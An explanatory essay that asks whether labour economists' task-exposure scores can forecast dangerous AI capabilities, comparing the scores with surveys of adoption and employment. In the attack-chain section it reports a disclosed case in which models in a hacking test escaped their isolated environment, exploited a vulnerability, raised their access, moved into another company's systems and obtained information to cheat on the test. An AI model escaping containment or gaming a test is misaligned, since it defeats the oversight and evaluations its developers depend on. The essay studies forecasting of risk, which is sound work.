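# Can the task-exposure methods used in labour forecasts predict dangerous AI capabilities?

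## What exposure scores measure and what a forecast of danger needs

Labour economists use task-exposure methods to estimate how much a new technology could affect different jobs. They break each occupation into tasks, rate each task by whether the technology could do it or speed it up, and combine the ratings into one number, the occupation's exposure score. Since 2023, much of this work has concerned large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments, financial institutions and international organisations now use the scores to try to anticipate disruption in the labour market.

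People who work on AI safety have a similar forecasting problem. They want to know when AI systems will be able to do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen, and when that ability will start to matter in practice. Break-ins and laboratory projects also consist of tasks, so the economists' method looks transferable. It is cheap, covers thousands of activities at once, and requires no dangerous experiments. How much of the method applies to dangerous capabilities depends on what the scores measure.

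### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks because technologies rarely take over whole jobs. Spreadsheets, for example, changed how bookkeepers add up columns but not how they chase missing invoices. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2003 paper by David Autor and two co-authors with popularising this view. Autor's team found that the American shift away from routine work between 1960 and 1998 happened overwhelmingly within occupations, so a count of job titles would have missed most of the effect of computers.

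Most exposure scores are built from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. It lists about 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks. A barber's tasks, for example, include cutting hair and cleaning instruments. The department surveys workers about each task and labels it "core" if at least 67% of them call it relevant and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5. It labels the rest "supplemental".

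O*NET describes only lawful American employment, and its coverage of that is incomplete. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that it has no separate category for data workers, the people whose labour goes into training AI systems. It also has no entries for criminal work such as extortion. Anyone who wants to apply the method to an attack must therefore write the list of tasks first, and the score will not account for any task they leave out.

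### From task ratings to a score

The most widely cited scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Their rubric turns on one test: would access to a language model cut the time that a task takes by at least half, at equal quality? Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The rater imagines a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, the usual software of the job and a chatbot, and then picks a label. E1 means that the chatbot alone would halve the time. E2 means that the chatbot alone would not, but that software built on top of it could, whether or not anyone has built that software yet. E0 covers everything else, including tasks that need hands or a great deal of contact with people. (Raters marked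 tasks that depend on image tools separately, and the authors then merged those with E2.)

An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. The occupation's score, β, is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones. For example, an invented occupation, the harbour registrar, has five tasks.

| Task | Type | Label | Score | Weight | Weight × score |
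|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to ship owners about unpaid fees | Core | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check cargo declarations against the port's own records | Core | E2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Inspect moorings on the quay | Core | E0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Interview crews in person after accidents | Core | E0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Translate safety notices | Supplemental | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 9 | 4 |

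The registrar's β is 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. Eloundou and colleagues also publish a lower bound, α, which ignores E2 tasks and is 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33 for the registrar, and an upper bound, ζ, which counts them in full and is 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56. They estimated that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

One of two choices that matter a good deal in this arithmetic is the half credit for software that does not exist yet. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven language models rate the O*NET tasks afresh. Using the version of their index calibrated to usage data, they found fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores gave at the usual weight of 0.5, but more when E2 tasks got no credit. They argue that data cannot settle the right weight, because it depends on how much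 unrealised potential a user wants to call exposure.

The other choice is to count tasks rather than hours. Suppose the registrar spends 45% of the week on moorings, 25% on interviews, 15% on cargo checks, 10% on letters and 5% on translation. Weighting the tasks by time lowers the score from 0.44 to about 0.23. The difference can be as large for real occupations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that 44% of a massage therapist's tasks count as exposed, mostly record-keeping and planning, but these tasks take up only 16% of the working time.

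Other exposure scores start from whole occupations or human abilities instead of individual tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes how Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose estimates first circulated in 2013, marked 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to nine O*NET traits, including persuasion, originality and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of full automation for 702 occupations. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked 2,000 online respondents whether each of ten AI applications, such as translation or image recognition, could be used for each of 52 human abilities. They weighted the answers by how much each occupation relies on each ability, then rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores zero. A Felten score therefore shows only how exposed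 an occupation is relative to others.

Several recent teams have had language models do all the rating. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, first had a model split each O*NET task into subtasks. For example, it split preparing a tax return into gathering the client's documents, computing the income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission. Models from three companies then judged how much time AI could save on each subtask, whether AI could finish it without a person, and whether a person keeps an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement. The score averages the three answers.

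For forecasting danger, asking whether a model can finish a task without a person is more useful than asking whether it can halve the time the task takes. The question about legal authority is less useful, since an attacker needs no licence. Raters may also struggle to distinguish these questions. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate how far a language model could automate each task outright. Steele and Cruz report that these ratings correlated with the exposure score β at about 0.94, so GPT-4's ratings barely separated helping with a task from taking it over.

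### How far raters disagree

An exposure rating is a judgement about a one-line description of work, and careful raters disagree. In the original exercise, GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same label about 66% of the time. On the most generous measure, ζ, the humans counted 15 occupations as fully exposed and GPT-4 counted 86. A slightly different prompt lowered GPT-4's average score from 0.33 to 0.26. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and so were often judging work they had never done.

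Newer models still disagree on exposure scores. When Yin, Vu and Persico gave three of them the same rubric and tasks, the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest (*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, 2026). Northwestern University's summary of the research, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, gives the range as 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% as high risk.

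Job rankings tend to vary less between raters than the scores do. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of a work activity and an occupational group, and weighted the ratings by what British workers say is important in their jobs. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. But the rank correlation between any two models was between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

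The harbour registrar shows why. A generous rater might decide that transcription software could halve the time for accident interviews, which turns an E0 into an E2 and raises β to 0.56. A strict rater might doubt that anyone could build the cargo-checking tool, which lowers β to 0.33. A report that counts jobs as "highly exposed" from 0.5 upwards would include the registrar under the first rating but not the second. But if the generous rater is equally generous to accountants and roofers, the registrar still ranks between them. Henseke and colleagues tested this directly by raising how much faster a task had to become to count, from 25% to 50%. The share of jobs above 0.5 dropped from 29% to 4%, but the order of the ratings hardly changed.

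However, according to Northwestern University, the rankings in the study by Yin and her colleagues "barely correlate with each other". The findings may conflict partly because the teams asked for ratings differently. Yin's team used the original rubric, which gives each task a single label, whereas Henseke's team asked for probabilities spread over the labels. When Henseke's team tried the single-label version, its ratings agreed with the same model's probability-based ratings at only 0.57, which was lower than the agreement between any two of the team's nine models. The ranking is therefore the more reliable part of an exposure score if raters can express degrees, but it still needs checking.

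Studies also differ on which kinds of work raters disagree about. Lund and colleagues, drawing on the work of Yin's team, find the disagreement in supervisory jobs and in jobs that mix thinking with physical work. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared eight models and found it in administrative and clerical duties, where the models had interpreted the rubric in different but defensible ways. Raters do seem to agree on which tasks AI cannot do. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models each gave a score of zero to between 42.8% and 43.9% of tasks, but they differed on how exposed the rest were.

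Averaging over many models removes some of this noise, but not errors that all the models share. Such errors can arise because language models learn from much the same text, including text about what AI can do. Henseke and colleagues concede that no panel of models could reveal them. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) converts five sets of scores into percentile ranks before combining them, and warns that "high" exposure means high only in comparison with other occupations.

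### Dangerous capability, uplift and attack chains

A career adviser can work with a ranking, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model has reached the level of ability needed to do some particular thing. AI companies write such levels into their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls them capability thresholds and defines them as points at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. A ranking of attack steps would still help a company choose which steps to test first.

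A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm, either through misuse or through the system's own actions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies the term only to an ability that weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. On that definition, the danger depends on who has the model. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide centrifuges, so it would help a private person little but might help a state that already has a nuclear industry.

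Uplift measures how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other tools available. If 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with textbooks and a search engine, and 25 out of another 100 complete it when they also have an AI model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If 25 people in the first group had completed it, the uplift would be zero, however good the model's answers were.

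Exposure ratings include a comparison of this kind, since raters imagine a worker who has all the usual software for the job. But that worker can already do the task, and the rating measures only the time saved. Much of the worry about dangerous tasks concerns people who cannot already do them. CSIS treats a capability as significantly dangerous if it lets more people achieve the harmful outcome, or if it makes the attempt substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide, and time saved covers only part of this.

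An attack chain is the sequence of steps that an attacker must complete to cause harm. In a case from July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking skill had escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves greater access rights, moved across systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Each step made the next one possible. An exposure score is an average, so success on four tasks can make up for failure on a fifth, but one failed step in an attack chain can end the attempt. Eloundou and colleagues listed a mild form of this problem among the weaknesses of their method, because some tasks in ordinary jobs have to wait for others.

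A usable forecast of danger therefore specifies an actor, an outcome, a comparison without AI, and a date. "AI will be able to hack hospitals" gives only a vague outcome. An invented forecast with all four elements is that by the end of 2027, a criminal group of five people with ordinary programming skills will be able to break into a mid-sized hospital's network within a week, which the same group could not do in a year without AI. Events could prove that forecast wrong. CSIS asks for nearly the same things from anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities. It also asks which bottleneck the model weakens and which physical constraints remain, but it does not ask for a date, because a test describes a model that already exists.

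Of these requirements, an exposure score specifies an actor (the average worker in a lawful occupation), an outcome (the same product in half the time) and a comparison (today's office software). It does not specify a date. "GPTs are GPTs" (Eloundou et al.), the source of the best-known scores, says in its abstract that it makes no predictions about when such models will be developed or adopted.

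### The capability date, the use date and the harm date

"When will AI be dangerous?" can refer to three dates. The capability date is when AI can do a task. The use date is when people start using AI for that task. The harm date is when that use causes large effects. For tax returns, these are the day a model can prepare one properly, the day accountants rely on it, and the day fees or jobs in the trade visibly change.

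Labour economists already distinguish between the release of an AI system and its widespread use. Dominski, Boes and Lee give each generation of AI a release date and a later "inflection date", when people began to use it widely at work. They put the inflection date for chatbots at March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, and the date for AI agents, which carry out long jobs with little supervision, at January 2026. The gaps for attackers may be longer or shorter than those for firms. In the Hugging Face case there was no gap of the usual kind, because the models acted by themselves, without anyone having to decide to adopt them for the purpose.

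Exposure scores bear only on the capability date. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions that relies on β, says the measure "is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI", and BLS tells readers not to take its categories as a probability of adoption or a forecast of employment. Observed exposure, a later variant that counts only tasks for which a platform's records show AI use, comes closer to the use date. A score gives only a bound on the capability date. If a rater correctly labelled a task E1 in early 2023, AI could speed up that task by then. If the rater correctly labelled it E0, AI could not, and the label doesn't indicate whether that would take six months or thirty years. E2 is even harder to interpret because it combines an ability that existed with a product that might not have.

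The bound holds only for the models that the raters had in mind. The 2023 rubric described a system that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing of the past year unless the user supplied it. The rubric that Mouchel and colleagues wrote in 2026 describes one that plans, browses the web and works in office software through the user's accounts, so an E1 rating refers to a different system in each rubric. BLS notes that the theoretical scores in its 2026 product assume AI no later than mid-2023. Lund and colleagues call the 2023 scores "signals, not forecasts", and estimate that the best models have since gained about 26% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of test results. That gain confirms that the scores are old, but it cannot be used to identify any particular task that AI has newly become able to do.

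Fresh ratings can help date when AI gained a capability. Dominski and colleagues rated the same subtasks for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. If a subtask scores low for reasoning models and high for agents, AI became able to do it between those two stages. The same procedure would work for the steps of an attack if the raters knew the field, but all the resulting intervals would be in the past. To get a future date, a forecaster could ask raters to imagine a stronger model and mark which steps it could complete, but would need a separate forecast of AI progress to estimate when that model will arrive.

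## Exposure scores compared with recorded adoption and employment

Most exposure scores rate what technology could do and include no timeline. They have a reputation for predicting job losses that did not happen on time, but much of that error came from readers who treated the scores as forecasts of timing. Adoption and employment records can still test other implications of the scores. If the scores are accurate, people in highly rated occupations should use AI more than people in low-rated ones, and their use should eventually approach the rated level. It is less clear that employment should then fall, because a tool that speeds up a job can leave the number of jobs unchanged or raise it.

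### The dates attached to older estimates

Frey and Osborne's 2013 study put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. *Behind the headline number*, a critical review of the study, takes this to mean "in the next 10 to 20 years". But in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) call the figure an estimate of exposure, not a prediction. They quote the study's aim, which was to find the share of employment that computers could replace "over some unspecified number of years". They had warned that the actual pace would depend on factors the study left out.

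Osborne and Frey's own examples show how long predicted job losses can take to happen. In 2013, the experts who labelled occupations by hand marked waiters as safe from automation, but the statistical model classed them as at risk. Osborne and Frey count the 2016 opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as a success for the model. Eatsa showed that one kind of restaurant could manage without waiters, but not when others would follow. Osborne and Frey also recall that Herbert Simon predicted the decline of routine office jobs in 1960, and that economists later found these jobs disappearing from 1980 onwards. Farming employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now. Someone who rated farm work as open to mechanisation in 1900 would have been right, but most of the jobs took decades to disappear.

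This reading protects the 47% from the charge of bad timing, but it also means that no employment figure from any single year could count against it. Nobody could refute a similar estimate for hacking, and it would give a safety team little help in deciding what to do this year.

In 2007, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were at high risk of offshoring. He scored occupations from 0 to 100 based on whether the work has to happen at a particular place and whether its quality suffers when it is delivered remotely. His time horizon was loose. A hostile commentary, the Cato Institute's *offshore miscalculations*, quotes him as looking ahead a "decade or two".

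A decade later Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. Press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) gives the details for the 26 occupations that Blinder had called "highly offshorable". Fifteen of them had added jobs and eleven had cut them, and the group as a whole had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. However, Blinder's scores did track the growth of working from home. The share of Americans who work at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and over the last of those decades it rose most in the occupations he had scored highest. (Ozimek wrote for Upwork, a platform for remote freelancers, which has an interest in that finding. His data also cover only the near end of Blinder's horizon.)

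Blinder correctly identified work that people could do from a distance, but employers mostly used that possibility to let Americans work from home. Better measurement of the scores would not have helped. *Alternative measures of offshorability* compared workers' own reports with the judgements of professional coders, and every measure put the offshorable share at about 25%, but offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or layoffs. Forecasts of dangerous capability face the same difficulty, because a model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them, and a rating of its ability does not predict which use will dominate.

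### Which occupations use AI

Surveys can now be used to test whether exposure scores rank occupations correctly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults. Since August 2025, the survey has shown each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they perform and which they regularly use generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

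Dominski and colleagues compared the survey's answers with exposure scores for 141 occupations, in which adoption ranged from 5% to 87% of workers. The upper-bound score ζ from Eloundou and colleagues, which gives full credit to tasks that need extra software, explained 54% of the variation in adoption. At 100%, the score would have predicted each occupation's adoption rate exactly, and at 0%, it would have done no better than guessing the average. The ratings date from 2023 and the survey answers from 2025 and 2026, so the ratings preceded most of this adoption.

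Some scores did less well. Bick and colleagues tested six on a slightly different set of occupations from the same survey: the three versions from Eloundou's team, the ability-based score by Felten and colleagues, a 2018 rating by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of how well work suits machine learning, and a 2020 score by Webb based on the overlap between job tasks and patents.

| Score | Year | What it rates | Variation in adoption explained |
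|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | 2018 | Suitability for machine learning | 0.6% |
| Webb | 2020 | Overlap between tasks and patents | 23% |
| Felten | 2021 | Reliance on abilities that AI applications support | 53% |
| Eloundou, α | 2023 | Tasks that a chatbot alone speeds up | 4.5% |
| Eloundou, β | 2023 | The same, plus half credit for tasks needing extra software | 40% |
| Eloundou, ζ | 2023 | The same, with full credit for those tasks | 50% |

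The best-performing score predates ChatGPT, which is encouraging for forecasting. But another score from before ChatGPT explained almost nothing, and in 2021 nobody had the adoption data to tell which was better. The three Eloundou versions differ only in how much credit they give for extra software, and α was a poor guide because it gives none. Raters who judged the steps of an attack by what a chatbot can do alone would repeat that mistake.

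The relationship looks much weaker in Germany. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared exposure with AI use reported in a representative survey of German employees, and found that exposure alone accounted for 14% of the variation in use across occupations. The choice of exposure score alone could produce a difference this large, since the share in the American data ranges from under 1% to 53% depending on the score.

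The German answers are also older, from 2024, when fewer people used AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that only 12% of workers in 35 European countries used generative AI for their jobs that year, with national figures from under 3% to about 25%. When few people in any occupation use a tool, individual enthusiasm probably explains more of the differences between occupations. The paper still found that exposure strongly predicted use, more so in countries where more people regularly use computers and receive training at work, and among workers who have degrees or a say in workplace decisions. In Korea, where 51.8% of workers use generative AI at work, a survey described in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) also found more use in occupations with higher scores. Someone would have to compare one score with both surveys for the same year to find out how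 much of the gap between 14% and 54% comes from the country, the year or the score.

Some of the unexplained variation is sampling noise. The American comparisons include occupations with as few as 20 respondents. If the true adoption rate in such an occupation is 45%, the rate measured from 20 respondents will often be off by 11 percentage points or more. Weighting by the number of respondents reduces this noise but does not eliminate it.

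Bick and colleagues used ζ to predict each occupation's AI adoption rate, and the largest errors still follow a pattern. The score predicted that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but only 8% did. For medical secretaries the figures were 61% and 17%, and for bank tellers 52% and 18%. The team suspects that confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and weak incentives hold these workers back. The score was too low for the lawful occupations whose skills are closest to a hacker's. It predicted 57% for both information security analysts and network administrators, but 85% of the analysts and 82% of the administrators used AI.

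Even a perfect ranking of occupations would leave most of the variation in who uses AI unexplained. In the American survey, a worker's detailed occupation accounts for about 18% of that variation, and the occupation's ζ score accounts for 8%. For single tasks, Bick and colleagues found that the task explained 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, while task and worker together explained 44%. Some people therefore use AI for much of their work while colleagues with the same duties do not. No task in the survey had an adoption rate above 70%.

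Labour forecasts need averages, so this variation between people may have little effect on them. It matters a great deal for a forecast of attacks, because the use date depends on the first capable people to try, and the average date across everyone who could try may be years later. Bick and colleagues also found signs that using AI for some tasks makes a person more likely to use it for others. They estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a person's other tasks done with AI raised the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 percentage points. If that also holds for unlawful work, someone who already writes ordinary software with AI would be more likely to try it on an unlawful task.

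### Forecasts and fits

Lindenlaub and colleagues raised the explained share in Germany from 14% to almost 60% by adding costs and wages. In their model, a worker's tasks go to AI when that is profitable, which depends on AI's productivity at the task, the cost of using it, and the worker's productivity and wage. They estimated worker productivity relative to pay, converted exposure scores into AI productivity, and inferred the cost of using AI for each task from who had adopted it. Their index differs substantially from an exposure-only model for about 30% of workers.

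The inferred costs make the 60% hard to interpret. Suppose two tasks have the same exposure rating, productivity and pay, but half of the workers use AI for one and only a tenth use it for the other. The model attributes the difference to a higher user cost for the less popular task. Because that cost was inferred from the low adoption, the model will then reproduce the low adoption. The exercise is not entirely circular, because the costs belong to tasks and many occupations share tasks, so a single set of costs could fail to match the pattern across occupations. But the 60% measures how well the model fits the same adoption data used to infer the costs. The model would be making a forecast if the team used the costs inferred from the 2024 survey, unchanged, to predict adoption in a later year or in another country.

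Anyone building such a model for dangerous tasks would lack the necessary data before reaching that test. Inferring user costs requires a survey of whether people use AI for each task, and no representative survey collects this information from criminals.

A different kind of hindsight affects the scores that Dominski and colleagues built themselves for four stages of AI. The increase in an occupation's score between the chatbot and reasoning-model stages explained 60% of the variation in adoption, compared with 54% for ζ. But the three models that produced the scores, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, all come from the recent generation, and they rated the earlier stages from written descriptions. Their training text very likely included accounts of what chatbots did well and who adopted them. The prompts also asked the models to consider economic, regulatory and organisational constraints,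 and the team kept the more conservative answer, so knowledge of actual adoption could directly influence the scores.

Dominski and colleagues had also seen the results when they preferred changes in exposure to levels. The level of exposure at the agent stage explained 32% of adoption, and the change from the earliest stage to the agent stage explained 51%. They sensibly argue that using the change isolates what generative AI added to older machine learning, but a forecaster in 2023 would have had to choose without this comparison. The Eloundou ratings predate this adoption data, so they are better evidence that exposure scores can forecast a ranking, even though they explain slightly less.

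The team's score for older machine learning had a correlation of −0.01 with the use of generative AI. A ranking made for one kind of AI can thus be useless for the next, and a ranking of attack steps made for chatbots might not hold for agents.

### How much of the exposed work people do with AI

An exposure score can rank occupations well and still greatly overstate how much their workers use AI. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared the Eloundou ratings, for Anthropic, with usage records from the company's Claude models. By those ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but the usage records covered 33% of those tasks.

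The 33% is an observed exposure score. To calculate it, Massenkoff and McCrory start with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as possible to speed up, with or without extra software, and keep only those that appear often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and tasks that a person works on with Claude get half. They then average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

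Suppose Claude's usage records for the harbour registrar, the invented occupation from the previous section, include people drafting letters about unpaid fees with its help and software using it to translate notices automatically, but no cargo checks. The letters take 10% of the week and contribute 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, the translation takes 5% and contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the cargo checks contribute nothing. Observed exposure is therefore 0.10, lower than the time-weighted exposure score of about 0.23.

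Delay must explain some of the gap between 33% and 94%, but not all of it. Part of the gap comes from the half weight for assisted work, tasks that fall below the minimum frequency, and work that people do with other companies' models. The records are also from August and November 2025, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* notes. Authorising drug refills is an example of delay. Eloundou and colleagues rated it as a task that a chatbot alone could speed up, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree, yet they never saw Claude doing it. They suggest several reasons for slow uptake, including legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks.

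About 97% of the recorded use fell on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as possible to speed up, and only 3% on tasks they had rated as out of reach. This low share of misses is the more reassuring part of the comparison for forecasts of danger, because a missed capability does more harm than a false alarm. However, it comes from lawful office work, where the raters knew the technology well and had a standard task list.

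Observed exposure describes Claude's customers, who differ from the workforce, and this weakness matters more the broader the conclusions drawn from it. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, divide each occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of employment. Computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of American jobs but generate 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those from business customers, which is about 9 and 15 times their share of jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but generate 0.7% of conversations. More data from the same platform will not correct this, because it will come from the same kind of customers.

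The choice of platform also affects what researchers conclude about jobs. Yin and Ogut rebuilt a usage-based exposure score ten times, keeping the task ratings and statistical method the same but taking conversation shares from different Claude releases and from Microsoft Copilot. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. Replacing Claude's consumer records with its business records reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that contained both. When they reweighted the scores to match the actual workforce, the Claude-based estimate shrank by 93%, to a value indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, shrank by 42%.

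Chat records also contain errors from the software that sorts conversations into tasks. The software has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so it tends to pick a generic activity. Bick and colleagues found that over 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. When they compared task shares from Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and their own survey, no two sources had a correlation above 0.4. Without information about the user, a classifier would also struggle to distinguish a security tester's network scan from an attacker's. Records of banned accounts have a selection bias because they contain only the misuse that AI companies caught.

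As one validation of their measure, Massenkoff and McCrory report that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth between 2024 and 2034 for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The Eloundou score alone shows no such relationship. This support is weak because Yin and Ogut found that 45% of the association disappears once the score reflects the workforce, and because Massenkoff and McCrory themselves say that the Bureau's past projections, though right about direction, predicted little more than extending existing trends would have.

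### Employment since ChatGPT

More than three years of employment data since ChatGPT's release show no clear aggregate effect from AI. Dominski and colleagues compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They tested whether, among occupations with similar workers, employment grew more slowly where AI exposure had risen more. For each additional 12 points of exposure on their 100-point scale, employment was about 1.9% lower, with a margin of error from nearly 5% lower to 1% higher. Unemployment showed no significant difference either.

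The exception is workers under 30, whose number fell by about 8% for each 12 points of additional exposure, with the steepest fall among those without a degree. Because under-30s make up about a quarter of employment in these occupations, this drop would lower the total by about 2%, which is close to the aggregate estimate. A flat total can therefore include a substantial loss for one group. Unemployment among these young workers did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer of them rather than laying more off.

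Computer and mathematical occupations gained more exposure than any other group but account for only 2% of the estimated fall for young workers. Office and administrative support accounts for 42%, with customer service representatives contributing heavily. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 30% of customer service representatives use generative AI, half the predicted rate. This may be because employers have automated the enquiries directly, so no worker reports using the tool. Massenkoff and McCrory do find customer service tasks increasingly often in traffic from companies that have built Claude into their own software. If that explanation is right, asking people what they use will miss some of the most important adoption, and it would miss an autonomous attack for the same reason.

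Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the fall. Dominski and colleagues cite American payroll, résumé and job-posting data that show similar declines. They also cite Nordic records that show little effect on young workers, and studies that date the American decline to before ChatGPT or attribute it to remote work. Their own data show no such pattern in the years before generative AI. When they controlled for how common remote work was in each occupation and how that had changed, the decline shrank by up to half.

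Three-year comparisons that end in 2025 give a fall of 3% to 5%. The 8% figure depends on the first two quarters of 2026, when, by the team's dating, AI agents came into wide use at work. Two quarters are too few to separate the effect of agents from that of anything else that changed early in the year.

Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment because they consider it the most direct measure of harm to workers. The gap in unemployment between the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and those with none has hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%. The data through early 2026 show no such increase. For workers aged 22 to 25, they found that the rate of starting new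 jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that is barely statistically significant. Some of the people not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to study.

These designs all compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so none can detect a change that affects everyone equally. Henseke's European study looked for an earlier sign, a change in the tasks workers report doing, and found no clear effect. Most of its interviews were in the first half of 2024, when about one worker in eight had adopted the technology, so a large effect on the average job would have been surprising.

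## Economic models of delay, and which delays apply to attackers

Workers use AI for far fewer tasks than it could speed up, and it has barely affected overall employment so far. Economists explain such lags mainly by cost, the complementary investment a technology needs before it pays off, and bottlenecks elsewhere in the work. They developed these explanations for firms, but criminal groups, states and AI systems that act by themselves face only some of these delays. A forecaster therefore cannot predict when an attack will happen by adding the lag seen in firms to the date when AI becomes capable of it.

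### Output per dollar

A firm gains nothing from handing a task to AI if a person does it more cheaply. Lindenlaub and colleagues therefore compare AI with the particular worker who does the task now. Written as a formula, a firm adopts AI for a task when

A ÷ c > x ÷ w

where A is what AI produces in an hour, c is the hourly cost of using it, x is what the worker produces in an hour and w is the hourly wage. Each side is output per dollar. An exposure score bears only on A.

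Suppose a harbour registrar earns $40 an hour and takes half an hour to write a letter about an unpaid fee, so each letter costs $20. An AI draft costs 10 cents and takes the registrar 15 minutes to check, for a total of $10.10, so the port adopts AI. In a second port, a clerk on $15 an hour writes the same letters at the same speed for $7.50 each, but only the registrar may check an AI draft, so using AI would still cost $10.10. The second port keeps the clerk, even though the letters have the same exposure rating in both ports.

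Fixed costs make automation even harder to justify. If connecting the software to the port's records costs $20,000, the first port must send about 2,000 letters to recover that cost, which takes five years at 400 letters a year. MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms' automation efforts worth the investment* states that, in general, automation is worthwhile only if machines are cheaper than labour and the firm performs the task often enough to spread the fixed cost.

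In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and four co-authors estimated the cost of building computer vision systems, which interpret images, for tasks that counted as exposed. At the prices of the time, automation would have saved American firms money on tasks that made up only 23% of the wages they paid for this exposed work. Most tasks then needed a specially trained system. General-purpose models spread the cost of development over millions of users, so a firm now pays mostly for integration and checking.

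Attackers make a similar calculation, with different numbers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, name four things that would lead attackers to adopt AI: lower costs, the ability to work on many victims at once, less need for expertise, and a better chance of getting past defences. For a novice who cannot write working attack code, x is zero, and any AI that can write it at a price the novice can afford passes the test. An experienced hacker already has good tools, many of them free, and AI has to beat those.

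Attackers can go years without using a technique if a cheaper method works. Since 2013, researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a recognition system misreads them. The capability had existed for years, but as of early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the main version of the technique to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera wore a mask instead.

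### Spending before the payoff

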